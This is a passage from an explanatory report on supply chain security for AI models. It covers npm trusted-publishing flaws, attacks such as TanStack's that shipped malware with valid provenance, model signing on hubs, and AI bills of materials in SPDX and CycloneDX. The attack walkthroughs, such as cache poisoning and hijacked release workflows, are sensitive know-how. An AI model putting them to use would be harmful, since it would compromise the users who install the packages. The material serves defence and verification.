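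An attacker can also obtain exactly the same name. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, has a feature called trusted publishing, which lets a maintainer name a GitHub repository and workflow that may publish a package. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports a finding by the firm Bloom Security that when maintainers renamed, moved or deleted those repositories, anyone could register the old name and publish the package with valid build provenance. Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month.

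GitHub gives each repository a permanent number as well as a name and puts both in the token, but npm compared only the names. According to npm's documentation, the first successful publication now ties the arrangement to the repository's permanent identity. Nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw before GitHub announced the change on October 2, 2026. The seller's notes have the same weakness. If Fennel moves to a new GitHub name and a stranger takes the old one, a seller that still expects the old name will accept the stranger's signatures.

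An employee whom Fennel has given access to the release account can sign a sabotaged M, and every check will pass. The log doesn't prevent this. It only lets colleagues discover the release, if someone other than the insider compares the log's entries with the list of planned releases. Sigstore overstated the protection when it launched the library, writing that the log would prevent a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them.

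Keyless signing does help once the employee leaves, because they could still sign with a copied private key but not with a closed account. Fennel can also tell users to accept only signatures from its release workflow. The insider would then have to change the code or the workflow, which leaves a record in the repository.

### Malicious releases with valid provenance

Attackers can hijack workflows too, as happened in May 2026 to TanStack, an open-source project that publishes widely used JavaScript libraries. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), the attacker began on May 10 by proposing a code change that looked harmless. One of TanStack's workflows ran code from such proposals with the project's own privileges. The attacker's code put poisoned files into a cache that the release workflow also used.

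The next day, maintainers merged some unrelated changes and the release workflow loaded the cache. The malware read the workflow's login token from the machine's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. These versions stole passwords and cloud credentials from the machines that installed them. The worm then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

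Each TanStack release had valid provenance, signed through Sigstore, that named the correct repository, workflow and branch. SLSA (2026) points out that a check of the expected builder would have passed, because the pipeline was the real one. SLSA also corrected reports that the packages met its Build Level 3. npm's provenance meets Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and authenticated provenance. Level 3 also requires that one build can't tamper with another's cache or reach the signing secrets, which would have blocked this attack. SLSA is defending its own framework, but those requirements do correspond to the steps the attacker took.

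Outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes. TanStack had no internal alert for it, and acknowledged that the attack might have gone unnoticed much longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken some tests. A cautious verifier could use Rekor's timestamps to refuse signatures less than a few days old. That works for attacks that people catch quickly, but a hidden flaw in a model's weights could take months to find.

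The second case is closer to the purchasing agent because the package was an MCP server, a program that gives an agent access to a tool through the Model Context Protocol. The purchasing agent's catalogue search could be one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports the findings of the security firm CloudSEK. On September 9, 2026, somebody used the account of the maintainer of @dforge-core/dforge-mcp for 105 minutes.

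The attacker changed three lines so that any change to the main branch would start a release, then rewrote the release workflow so that it could publish unattended. The first malicious version didn't install. The next remained the latest version for almost 36 minutes, again with valid provenance. Once somebody started the server, it opened a remote shell, which allows control of the machine from outside. CloudSEK found no evidence that the attacker had got into any organisation this way, so the harm may have been small. The provenance identified the attacker's commit (the recorded change to the code), so a reader could have used it to find the malicious change, but only someone who already suspected the release would have read it.

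Red Hat, a large company with its own security staff, had a similar failure. *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the attack to malware in a code editor extension, which the attacker used to take over a GitHub account on May 29 and then alter 32 packages. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, says that these packages also had valid provenance and that the malicious versions averaged about 80,000 downloads a week in total. Red Hat says that none of them reached its products.

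Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (2026) reports that PyPI, the Python package registry, now warns users when a release comes from a different repository or workflow than the previous version. This would catch a thief who publishes from somewhere new, but it wouldn't have caught the TanStack attack, which came from the usual repository and workflow.

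All of these cases involve software packages, but a producer that signs a model from a GitHub workflow depends on the same kind of token. One defence SLSA suggests is for independent parties to rebuild a package from its source code and compare the results, which would expose a poisoned build. They can do this for the agent's scaffold if its build is reproducible, but not for M's weights, which repeated training seldom reproduces.

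### Withdrawing a signature

Suppose Fennel learns in July that M contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a certain input triggers. It can take M off the hub and sign a replacement, but it can't make the old signature fail. Cancelling the certificate would achieve nothing, because it expired in March and verifiers only check whether it was valid at 14:02 that day. The log entry also stays, because entries can't be removed from Rekor, according to the abstract of a KubeCon talk (2025). The library's four steps for verifying M don't include checking for a withdrawal notice.

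With Sigstore, verifiers revoke artifacts instead of keys, and they do so in their own policy. Sigstore's *Don't Panic* gives the example of a company that checks software before running it. If one file is bad, the company adds its digest to a blocklist, which its verification software checks before any signature. If someone has stolen an account, the company first removes that account from its list of accepted signers and replaces anything the thief may have put into production. It then searches Rekor for everything the account signed, and the rightful owner helps to work out when the theft began. Once the owner has recovered the account, the company can accept it again, because no stolen long-term key remains in circulation.

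A thief who steals a bare key can keep using it, so Fennel has to replace it and get the new one to everybody. The seller also can't tell signatures Fennel made before the theft from ones the thief made and backdated, unless something else recorded when Fennel signed.

A single signature can be cancelled where one company controls the checking. AWS's *Revoke signatures generated by Signer* describes how an AWS customer can irreversibly revoke one signature, after which Amazon's services refuse to deploy the file. The seller has no such central checkpoint. Sigstore's procedure suits a company that decides what runs on its own machines, but here the operator decides whether M keeps running. The seller can only keep its own blocklist and refuse to deal with agents that declare a model on it.

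It first has to hear about the problem, perhaps from a notice on Fennel's website. It should then block the digest of the weights file, bb22, as well as the root digest, 7e07, because editing the configuration changes the root digest even if the backdoored weights stay the same. A quantised copy of M would still get past the blocklist, and it might well have the same backdoor.

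## Signatures on model hubs

The seller has the manifest that the operator attached for M and wants to compare it with a copy that didn't pass through the operator. The natural place to look is the hub where Fennel published M. M's page there may be marked "Signed" or "Verified". Depending on the hub, the mark can mean that Fennel signed the files, that the hub signed whatever somebody uploaded, or that somebody signed a change to the repository, the folder where the hub keeps M and its history.

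### Who signed what

The Coalition for Secure AI expects consumers to decide whose claims they accept, but a badge often doesn't show who is making the claim.

| What happened | Whom the downloader still has to trust |
|---|---|
| Fennel signed M's files before uploading them | Fennel, and the place where the downloader learned Fennel's key or identity |
| The hub signed the files that it received | The hub, for everything that happened to the files before it signed, and the security of Fennel's account |
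| Somebody signed a commit, a recorded change to the repository | That person, the hub if it alone can check the signature, and anyone who made unsigned changes later |

Hub signing is easier for Fennel, which doesn't have to manage keys or learn a new tool. But if an intruder at the hub replaces M's weights after the upload and before the hub signs, the hub signs the intruder's weights and every later check passes. If Fennel had signed M on its own machines, the check would fail. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu et al., 2024) describes the same trade-off for software packages. It places Docker Hub, which distributes container images, between hub signing and signing on the developer's own machines. Image maintainers sign their own images, but a service run alongside the hub stores the signing material, so users have to trust that service too.

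Signed commits are the weakest of these for a downloader. A Git commit identifies the complete set of files at that moment, so Schorlemmer and colleagues are a little too narrow in saying that its signature covers only the changes in that commit. But the signer may have corrected one line of the description without looking at the weights, which a colleague uploaded months before. The next commit can also replace the weights without being signed.

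Hugging Face also labels files "Safe" when its scanners find no malware, leaked passwords or similar problems, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). This label is not a signature. Scanning a file and verifying its signature are different checks, and a file with a valid signature can still be malicious. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, gives the example of the SolarWinds attack, in which backdoored software libraries went undetected for months partly because they had a valid signature.

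### NVIDIA's NGC catalogue

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes on NGC since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs each version in the OMS format just before publication. The user downloads the model, a separate signature file and NVIDIA's certificate, then checks them with the open-source library. All three come from NGC, so somebody who controlled its servers could replace them together. A seller that had kept the certificate from an earlier download would notice that it had changed.

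NVIDIA describes itself as the first major hub to offer cryptographic signing for hosted models. That claim is true only of signatures that cover a model's files, because Hugging Face already had signed commits by 2022.

NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature shows that NVIDIA published those files, not that Meta made them, so NVIDIA acts here as a hub. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* goes through the check for another copy of Llama 3.1, labeled "bf16-tool-calling-fix". The label suggests that somebody changed how the model handles tool calls. If so, at least one file probably differs from Meta's release. An operator that ran this copy and declared "Llama 3.1" would be correct, but a seller that compared the operator's manifest with Meta's own files would find a mismatch. The operator can avoid the confusion by naming the hub and the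 version label as well as the model.

According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the company has also adopted OMS for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. An operator that uses such a skill could also show the seller the skill's signature.

### Kaggle and the proposal that hubs sign uploads

Google's open-source security team worked with Kaggle, which Google owns, on a way for authors to get signatures without doing anything new. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes the prototype:

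1. The author uploads the model with the hub's usual tools.
2. The hub acts as the identity provider for keyless signing and vouches for the author's hub account.
3. The hub signs the model through Sigstore under that account's identity and stores the signature beside it.
4. The hub verifies the signature and shows the result on the model's page. Users can repeat the check on their own computers.

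The hub also controls which accounts may sign for an organisation. OpenSSF recommends that model hubs in general become identity providers in this way.

Kaggle's progress with OMS is unclear. OpenSSF wrote in July 2025 that it had integrated OMS into Kaggle, but called the work an experiment in the same article. Pearcy, of HiddenLayer, wrote that month that Google was prototyping it. In September 2025, people could still upload unverified models to Kaggle, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. The seller may not find a signature there.

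The proposal's great advantage is that it reaches authors who would never sign anything themselves. But the signature only ties a model to an account on the hub, and somebody still has to establish who owns that account. OpenSSF therefore goes too far when it says that users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from a spoofed account. Hubs can verify organisations, but *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic et al., 2023) put adoption on Hugging Face in 2022 at only 3.19 percent.

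The prototype also signs later than its own developers recommend. Mihai Maruseac of Google, who leads much of the work on OMS, advises people to sign a model when they train it. OpenSSF likewise wants producers to sign during training and hubs to check the signature when they receive the model. The two approaches could be combined if hubs signed only uploads that lack a producer's signature.

A hub could also vouch for the author's identity and leave the signing to the author. Fennel's own computer would then hash and sign M before the upload, using a certificate for Fennel's hub account, and nobody at the hub could change the files without breaking the signature. The hub could still certify an impostor as Fennel, but doing so would leave an entry in the public log.

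### Hugging Face, and producers who sign there

In September 2026, Hugging Face's own signing support covered commits. Its *Signing commits with GPG* explains that Git controls who may upload a commit but doesn't check whose name is on it, so anyone can make a commit in Elon Musk's name. To prove authorship, the author signs the commit with GPG, a signing program, and adds the public key to their Hugging Face account. The hub then marks the commit "Verified". It marks a commit "Unverified" if it can't verify the signature, and gives unsigned commits no mark.

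An outsider can't easily repeat this check, because Hugging Face has not published its users' keys. A user who asked for them in the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys* was told that the company had discussed the feature but had no date for it. Schorlemmer and colleagues also asked Hugging Face's engineers for access to the keys, but the engineers declined. Unless Fennel publishes its GPG key somewhere else, the seller has to trust the hub's report that the signature is valid.

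On June 8, 2026, Hugging Face added a way to publish models from automated workflows without a stored password. Its *Changelog* compares this to trusted publishing on npm and PyPI. The change makes it harder to steal upload access to Fennel's repository. GitHub or GitLab issues the token and Hugging Face only checks it, whereas in OpenSSF's proposal the hub issues the token. The announcement doesn't mention any signature on the uploaded files, so a downloader has nothing new to verify.

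Producers can sign model files themselves and use Hugging Face only to distribute the signed files. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (October 2025) announced that the company had done this for all of its Command models on Hugging Face.

IBM signs its Granite models with an OMS signature. It tells users to accept only signatures from Granite.Preview@ibm.com, and only if IBM's own login service verified that address. These details are on IBM's own website, so a thief who took over its hub account could not change them through that account. The instructions give the address in lower case in one sentence but with capitals in the command, and a program that compares addresses exactly would accept only one of them. IBM still called model signing experimental in April 2026.

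Hugging Face's "Verified" mark applies to commits, so a model can have a valid model.sig and no mark. The seller has to look for the signature in the file list.

### How many models have signatures

Jiang and colleagues copied 63,182 model repositories, nearly all of those on Hugging Face, on August 15 and 16, 2022. They found signed commits in 132, or 0.21 percent. Only two organisations verified by Hugging Face had any repositories with signed commits.

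The study by Schorlemmer and colleagues covers 2015 to 2023 and compares Hugging Face with three software registries. They included only projects with at least five versions, or at least five commits on Hugging Face. They examined 128,338 repositories on Hugging Face and a random tenth of the projects on Maven Central, the main registry for Java. The table gives their results for 2023.

| Registry | What they counted | Share with a signature | Share of those signatures that were valid |
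|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Package files | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Image tags | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Package files | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Commits | 0.06% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits were signed. Only 296 of the signatures were valid, or roughly one for every 6,800 commits. Schorlemmer and colleagues relied on the hub's badge to judge validity, and without the keys they couldn't find out why the rest had failed.

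They conclude that a registry's rules affect how many people sign and good tools affect whether the signatures work. Maven Central requires signatures. Docker Hub doesn't, but its signing tool doesn't produce faulty ones, which explains its perfect score. Famous attacks such as SolarWinds had no discernible effect on signing rates. These comparisons assume developers on different registries behave much alike, which is uncertain, and Hugging Face had too few signatures for the statistical tests. Still, it is hard to think of an explanation for Maven Central's 97 percent signing rate other than its signing requirement.

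Both studies cover only the period before the first stable OMS release in April 2025. They counted signed commits, so repeating their method would miss IBM's signatures. There seems to be no newer count for any model hub.

Newer figures for ordinary software come from *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which sampled packages from five registries. It found keyless signatures on at least one release of 43 percent of npm packages and 40 percent of PyPI packages. The rates for all packages are probably lower, because the sample contains only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years and over-represents projects that publish automatically. npm also signs every release with its own key, so its overall signing rate is 100 percent whether or not package authors sign.

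Platform signatures can inflate the figures for Git commits in the same way. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) reports valid signatures on 33.27 percent of about 869,000 commits. GitHub signs the commits that people make on its website, and without those and the commits made by bots, the rate was 9.65 percent. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59 percent of 5.87 billion public commits, and some of those signatures are probably GitHub's too. If hubs adopted OpenSSF's proposal, nearly every new model would soon have a signature, but that wouldn't be evidence that more producers were signing.

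For now, the absence of a signature on M tells the seller almost nothing about Fennel, since most producers don't sign.

### A reference digest for the seller

Suppose Fennel did sign M and put model.sig on the hub. Without downloading the weights, the seller can download that small file, check that Fennel signed the list in it, and compare the list with the operator's manifest. If both lists have bb22 for model.safetensors, the operator has declared the files that Fennel published under that name. The seller can then use what it knows about M to judge the declaration. This protects the seller from an operator that signs some other model's files itself and calls them M.

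The seller can often get a reference digest even if nobody signed the model. When a repository stores a large file with Git LFS, it keeps a placeholder containing the real file's SHA-256 digest, which an OMS manifest also lists by default, so the seller can compare the two. The seller is then relying on the hub and on nobody having broken into Fennel's account. The operator controls neither, which is probably good enough for an order of forty laptops. The operator should also name the commit it downloaded, because Fennel may have changed the repository since.

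A reference digest is much less useful if the operator runs a quantised copy, as people who run models on their own computers typically do. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a third party usually makes that copy. The third party can sign it, but could sign a backdoored copy just as easily. To link the copy to Fennel's weights, the seller would have to quantise those weights in exactly the same way and get the same digest.

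Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in August 2026 that had models in the GGUF format. Two had no suitable file, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the quantisation. This was partly unavoidable because GGUF has no field for how the quantising program was built. The build matters because some builds round once where others round twice, and the tiny difference can change the stored numbers.

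They then tried to rebuild eight files from four of these repositories. With only the published description, they could not reproduce any of the four 4-bit files. When they also matched the build's rounding and the number of bits used for each block of weights, they rebuilt seven of the eight exactly on an ordinary PC processor. They still needed the publisher's own calibration data, because recomputing it gave slightly different numbers. A determined seller could therefore trace some quantised copies back to M.

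## What an AI bill of materials states: SPDX and CycloneDX

Even after the seller has matched the operator's manifest with the one on the hub, it doesn't know what Fennel trained M on, which licence covers M or how M does on any test. Northgate can record these things in a BOM, using one of two main formats. SPDX, the System Package Data Exchange, is a Linux Foundation project. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Both formats began as ways to list the parts of ordinary software and later added AI models.

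### Packages and relationships in SPDX

An SPDX 3.0 document lists elements, such as packages, files, people and organisations, and the relationships between them. Sets of classes and rules called profiles extend SPDX to particular subjects. *Implementing AI Bill of Materials (AI BOM) with SPDX 3.0* (Bennet, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of an AI BOM as adding algorithms, data collection methods, frameworks, licences and compliance with standards to the usual software list. The AI profile provides the AIPackage class for a model or AI system, and the Dataset profile provides the DatasetPackage class. Both classes are kinds of software package, with the usual package fields plus some of their own.

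The SPDX specification gives each field a minimum and a maximum count, and a minimum of one makes the field mandatory. According to nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, a set of notes on the format, an AIPackage has five mandatory fields:

- the supplier
- the download location
- the version
- the purpose, which for M is "model"
- the release time

All five would apply equally to a spreadsheet program. The fields specific to AI are optional. ISO's *Information technology — SPDX® Specification V3.0* (2026), a draft international standard based on SPDX 3.0, lists 15 of them for an AIPackage. They cover the type of model, its domain, its hyperparameters (chosen settings such as the number of passes through the training data), test metrics, limitations, energy use, safety risk, degree of autonomy and how its makers trained it. Northgate could therefore leave all 15 blank in a valid entry for M,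 and it could also leave out every digest.

SPDX's "minimal example" of an AIPackage, a sentiment classifier, doesn't include all five mandatory fields. It gives the energy used for inference, 0.0000036 kilowatt-hours, but no supplier or release time, so it would be a poor template for Northgate.

A DatasetPackage has six mandatory fields: the type of data, who originated it, when they built it, when they released it, its purpose and where to download it. Optional fields cover known biases, noise, sensitive personal information, confidentiality, and how the makers collected and cleaned the data. SPDX's *DatasetType* lists types such as audio, image and graph, as well as "noAssertion" for data of unknown type. Northgate could use that value for D if Fennel had told it nothing.

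Relationships are elements too. Each has a "from" end, a type and one or more "to" ends. Northgate could write these for M:

- M `trainedOn` dataset D
- M `testedOn` the questions of benchmark T
- M `descendantOf` model B
- M `hasDeclaredLicense` Apache 2.0
- M `hasConcludedLicense` Apache 2.0, plus the terms of B's licence

The declared licence is the one that comes with the package, and the concluded licence is the one the BOM's author thinks applies. The two could differ if, for example, Fennel had put an Apache licence file in M's folder although B's licence restricts what people may do with models derived from it.

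These licence relationships are the only ones the profiles' conformance rules require. SPDX's *AI* requires exactly one of each kind for every AIPackage, and SPDX's *Dataset* has the same rule for datasets. No rule requires `trainedOn`, so a conformant BOM can leave out the training data. The ISO draft also allows "no assertion" as a licence value, which is better than a guess. The seller therefore learns very little from being told that Northgate's BOM conforms to the AI profile.

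### Who drew up the profiles, and the ISO revision

The short list of mandatory fields was deliberate. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2026), several of whom took part, describe in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* how a working group within SPDX drew up the profiles. The group formed in 2021 and held weekly one-hour online meetings open to anyone. By May 2024 it had met 82 times with 92 participants, only 20 of whom attended more than six meetings.

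The group considered 103 candidate fields, drawing on model cards (short, standard descriptions of models) and similar documents for datasets. Members included a field if it served the purpose of an AI BOM, SPDX had a way to represent it and they agreed that it was necessary. To encourage adoption, they made the fields most likely to exist in real projects mandatory. The final list has 20 fields for AI and 18 for datasets, including the mandatory ones. That makes 38, but Rajbahadur and colleagues give the total as 36.

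A year of public review, starting on May 8, 2023, produced 20 proposed changes to the AI parts, and the group accepted 16. SPDX published version 3.0 on April 16, 2024. Rajbahadur and colleagues then tested the profiles against regulations and six industry uses, interviewed ten practitioners and ran a case study in a multinational company. The results were favorable, but the team was evaluating its own design. They name CycloneDX as a credible alternative and don't claim that SPDX is the definitive format.

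The published international standard, ISO/IEC 5962:2021, describes SPDX 2.2.1, which has neither profile. The Linux Foundation submitted version 3.0 as a replacement through a procedure for existing specifications developed outside ISO. According to ISS, the Serbian standards institute, national bodies began a twelve-week vote on March 16, 2026. In June, ISO's catalogue listed the voting as closed and the standard as still under development. The draft's foreword says that the responsible committee adopted it, but this appears to be wording prepared for the final edition. The result of the vote does not seem to be public. Until ISO publishes the new edition, a contract that requires a BOM under ISO/IEC 5962 without naming an SPDX version refers to a version with no fields for models.

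SPDX (2026) released the first candidate for version 3.1 on January 26 and warned that features could still change. According to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* by Karen Bennet (2026), who co-chairs the AI and dataset group, the candidate updates both profiles, adds new ones for services and hardware, among others, and raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76. The plan for the second candidate includes the security of AI agents. SPDX's *News & Announcements* still listed no final 3.1 release in October 2026, so Northgate would use 3.0.1, which corrected minor errors in 3.0.

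### Model cards, recipes and claims in CycloneDX

CycloneDX dates from 2017 and gained its machine-learning bill of materials, or ML-BOM, in version 1.5.

| Version | Released | What it added for models |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | June 2023 | A component type for models, the model card, datasets, and formulation (how somebody made a component) |
| 1.6 | April 2024 | Declarations, which hold claims and evidence, and energy figures in the model card |
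| 1.7 | October 2025 | Citations, which record who supplied a piece of information |

Ecma International, a standards body in Geneva, published CycloneDX 1.6 as the first edition of its standard ECMA-424 in June 2024. It adopted the second edition, *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025), which covers version 1.7, in December 2025. CycloneDX's online overview still described version 1.7 in August 2026.

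M would be a component of type `machine-learning-model`. Most of what a reader would want to know about it goes into an object called `modelCard`, which has three main parts:

- The model parameters cover the task, the architecture, the form of the inputs and outputs, and the datasets.
- The quantitative analysis holds test results.
- The considerations cover intended users, technical limitations, ethical risks and effects on particular groups of people.

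CycloneDX illustrates this with an invented text-to-speech model. Its card gives a word error rate of 3.2 percent on general English, with a confidence interval from 3.0 to 3.5, and warns that quality drops sharply in other languages. The entry includes no digests, so a reader couldn't tell which files the card describes.

The `pedigree` field records what a component was derived from. In the same example, it names the base model and links to that model's own BOM and formulation. A formulation describes how a component was made, as workflows of tasks and steps. An author can record both the intended process and the steps that actually ran. Fennel could list B and dataset D as inputs to a fine-tuning workflow and model.safetensors as its output. A third party that quantised M could use formulation to record the build of the program it used and the calibration data, the details that Liu and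 Tsai found missing from files on Hugging Face.

Producers may not want to publish that much. Ecma International points out that they can move formulation into a separate BOM with its own access control. The seller would then see that the formulation exists but might not be allowed to read it.

In the declarations section, an author can state a claim about M and attach evidence for and against it. If one laboratory measured 71 percent on benchmark T and another measured 64 percent, Northgate could claim 71 percent and attach the first laboratory's report as evidence and the second's as counter-evidence. The section can also record how far M meets each requirement of a security standard, how confident the assessor is, and who signed off on the assessment. Northgate is unlikely to volunteer counter-evidence to a seller from which it wants credit, but a hired auditor might.

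Citations help with a different problem, which is that Northgate's BOM would mix facts from several sources. Northgate may have hashed the files itself but copied the licence from the hub and the benchmark score from Fennel. A citation points to one entry and records which person, organisation or tool supplied it and when. The seller still relies on Northgate for the citation, but it knows whom to ask about the entry.

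CycloneDX's *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* also defines properties for details that the model card lacks, including the number of parameters, the context length, the type of quantisation, the tokenizer and the chat template. It reserves a place for prompts but hasn't defined any properties there yet. The property for the fine-tuning method is named `tune_method`, but the taxonomy's own example uses `tuning_method`, so a program that looks for exact names would miss an entry copied from that example.

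### M in both formats

In SPDX, Northgate might record M's producer, its score on benchmark T, its training data and its ancestor as follows. The fragment leaves out the download location, the licences and the record of who created each element.

```
{ "type": "ai_AIPackage",
  "spdxId": "urn:example:M",
  "name": "M",
  "suppliedBy": "urn:example:FennelLabs",
  "software_packageVersion": "1.0",
  "software_primaryPurpose": "model",
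  "releaseTime": "2026-03-03T14:02:00Z",
  "ai_metric": [ { "type": "DictionaryEntry",
                   "key": "benchmark T", "value": "71%" } ] },
{ "type": "Relationship", "from": "urn:example:M",
  "relationshipType": "trainedOn", "to": [ "urn:example:D" ] },
{ "type": "Relationship", "from": "urn:example:M",
  "relationshipType": "descendantOf", "to": [ "urn:example:B" ] }
```

The same facts in CycloneDX look like this:

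```
{ "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "M",
  "version": "1.0",
  "publisher": "Fennel Labs",
  "pedigree": { "ancestors": [
    { "type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "B" } ] },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": { "datasets": [ { "ref": "D" } ] },
    "quantitativeAnalysis": { "performanceMetrics": [
      { "type": "benchmark T", "value": "71%" } ] } } }
```

CycloneDX nests almost everything inside M's entry, which makes the file easier for a person to read. SPDX keeps M, B and D as separate elements joined by relationships, which makes it easier for a program to find, say, every model trained on D. The two formats differ more in their finer details.

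| What Northgate wants to record | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Which data served for training and which for testing | Separate relationships | One list of datasets for both |
| A test score | A name and a value | Also a confidence interval and the part of the data it applies to |
| How Fennel made M | A text field, and a Build profile designed for software | Formulation |
| Whether the system acts autonomously | Yes, no or no assertion | No dedicated field |
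| Effects on particular groups of people | Known bias in a dataset, and free text on limitations | An assessment for each group |
| Evidence for and against a claim | Links and comments | Declarations |
| Who supplied the information | The creator of each element | The source of any single entry |
| Quantisation and chat template | General-purpose fields | Named extra properties |

Some of these gaps are easy to get around. The ISO draft of SPDX includes a class for carrying CycloneDX's extra properties, so Northgate could record M's type of quantisation in an SPDX document under its CycloneDX name. A CycloneDX author can note in a comment which dataset was used for testing. A person reading the BOM would understand these entries, but the seller's software might not be able to interpret them.

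For the laptop deal, CycloneDX seems slightly better because of its citations. If the seller already uses software that reads only SPDX, that probably matters more.

### Binding the BOM to the files

Both fragments identify M only by name and version, so Northgate has to add digests. Here is the weights file, first in SPDX and then in CycloneDX:

```
{ "type": "software_File", "name": "model.safetensors",
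  "verifiedUsing": [ { "type": "Hash",
    "algorithm": "sha256", "hashValue": "bb22" } ] }

{ "type": "file", "name": "model.safetensors",
  "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "bb22" } ] }
```

SPDX connects the file to M with a `contains` relationship, and CycloneDX lists it inside M's component. Northgate should do the same for the tokenizer and the configuration, because a BOM that lists only bb22 would also match a copy of M with an altered chat template.

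The safest course is to list the three file digests and quote the root digest, 7e07, separately in a comment that explains how to compute it. The hash fields name only the algorithm, and a reader who applied SHA-256 to any of M's files would never get 7e07, because it is a digest of digests. SPDX's own summary value for a package, the package verification code, usually differs from the root digest even for identical files, because it is computed from digests sorted by their own values instead of by file name.

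The BOM identifies the files by their digests, and Northgate signs it. The seller first verifies the signature to confirm that the BOM came from Northgate, then compares the BOM's three digests with those in Fennel's signed manifest, as it did with the operator's manifest.

CycloneDX allows a signature inside the BOM, covering either the whole document or a single part, such as one component or one annotation. In principle, Fennel could sign its own description of M, and Northgate could paste that into the agent's BOM unchanged and sign the rest. The seller would then know which statements came from the producer. SPDX 3.0 has no class for signatures, so Northgate would sign the finished file separately, for example with Sigstore. A separate signature covers the file's exact bytes, so a program that only rearranged the file would invalidate it. The ISO draft therefore defines a canonical form,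 which lets different programs write the same information in the same bytes.

Northgate could instead put the BOM inside a signed in-toto statement whose subject is 7e07. CycloneDX has registered an official type for such statements. This approach suits Fennel's BOM for M better than Northgate's BOM for the agent, because the agent as a whole has no single digest.

Northgate can link to Fennel's BOM instead of copying it into its own. A CycloneDX link consists of the other BOM's serial number and version. Authors are supposed to raise the version whenever they change the BOM, but nothing forces them to, so Northgate should also include the linked file's digest. An SPDX author can likewise attach a digest to an element defined in another document.

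### The G7 agencies' minimum elements

Since both formats leave so much optional, the seller might look for an outside list of what a good BOM contains. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published one on May 12. Cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries wrote it with the European Commission, and Italy's ACN and Germany's BSI led the work. It lists 50 elements in seven clusters, in addition to those the agencies expect for any software, and it isn't tied to either format.

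| Cluster | Number of elements | What Northgate might enter |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Northgate as the BOM's author, its signature, the format and version, the date |
| System level properties | 9 | M, scaffold 2.4 and the three tools; the flow of order data to the payment company |
| Models | 13 | M's name, version, producer, digest, licence, training methods and descent from B |
| Datasets properties | 10 | D's name, origin, digest, licence and any sensitive data |
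| Infrastructure | 2 | The software that runs the agent, and a link to a list of the hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Defences against planted instructions, and where to find known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Results of robustness tests, and uptime |

The metadata cluster lists the author of the BOM separately from the producer of each part. Northgate wrote the BOM and Fennel made M, so the seller should ask them different questions. The cluster also includes the "generation context", the stage at which the author gathered the information. A BOM that Northgate wrote from its design documents deserves less weight than one a tool produced from the installed software.

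The working group's list includes a digest for the model and a signature by the author, neither of which the SPDX profiles require. But its examples of a digest are a hash of the weights, of the model file or of "other model related artifacts", so Northgate could supply bb22 and leave out the tokenizer and configuration. An author without access to the files should enter "unknown", which matters for agents that use a model on somebody else's servers.

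The agencies also discussed an element for an AI system's autonomy, because it would help to estimate the damage if somebody compromised the system. They left it out, noting that countries may handle autonomy differently, including through safety requirements. The seller would want to know whether the purchasing agent can pay without a person's approval. SPDX has an optional field for autonomy, so it goes further than the G7 list in this one respect.

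Allan Friedman, who led work on software BOMs at the US agency CISA until July 2025, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* that he liked a lot of the clusters, but that many were "hard to measure or even hard to define" in the same way across organisations. The entry for security metrics has this problem because it gives robustness as an example but doesn't name a test. Two operators could both report "robustness: 90 percent" after running tests of very different difficulty.

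The working group says the list creates no requirements, and ANSSI, the French agency, expects it to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). The agencies also say that a BOM alone does not secure a supply chain and that users need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. On July 29, CISA and partner agencies published the general list for all software, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), calls it the starting point for any type of software and adds that AI systems may need more.

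### Which fields the seller can check

Ecma International notes that its standard does not define any way to enforce a BOM's accuracy or completeness, so the seller has to judge each field separately. It can recompute some fields from M's files and compare others with records kept by someone other than Northgate. For the rest, it has only the claim of whoever wrote the entry.

Some fields are hard to place. We have only Fennel's word that M descends from B, unless the two models still share some weights files. The entry for D has to be split, because the site that hosts D can confirm that D exists and has a certain digest, but only Fennel knows whether it trained M on D and whether it used any other data.

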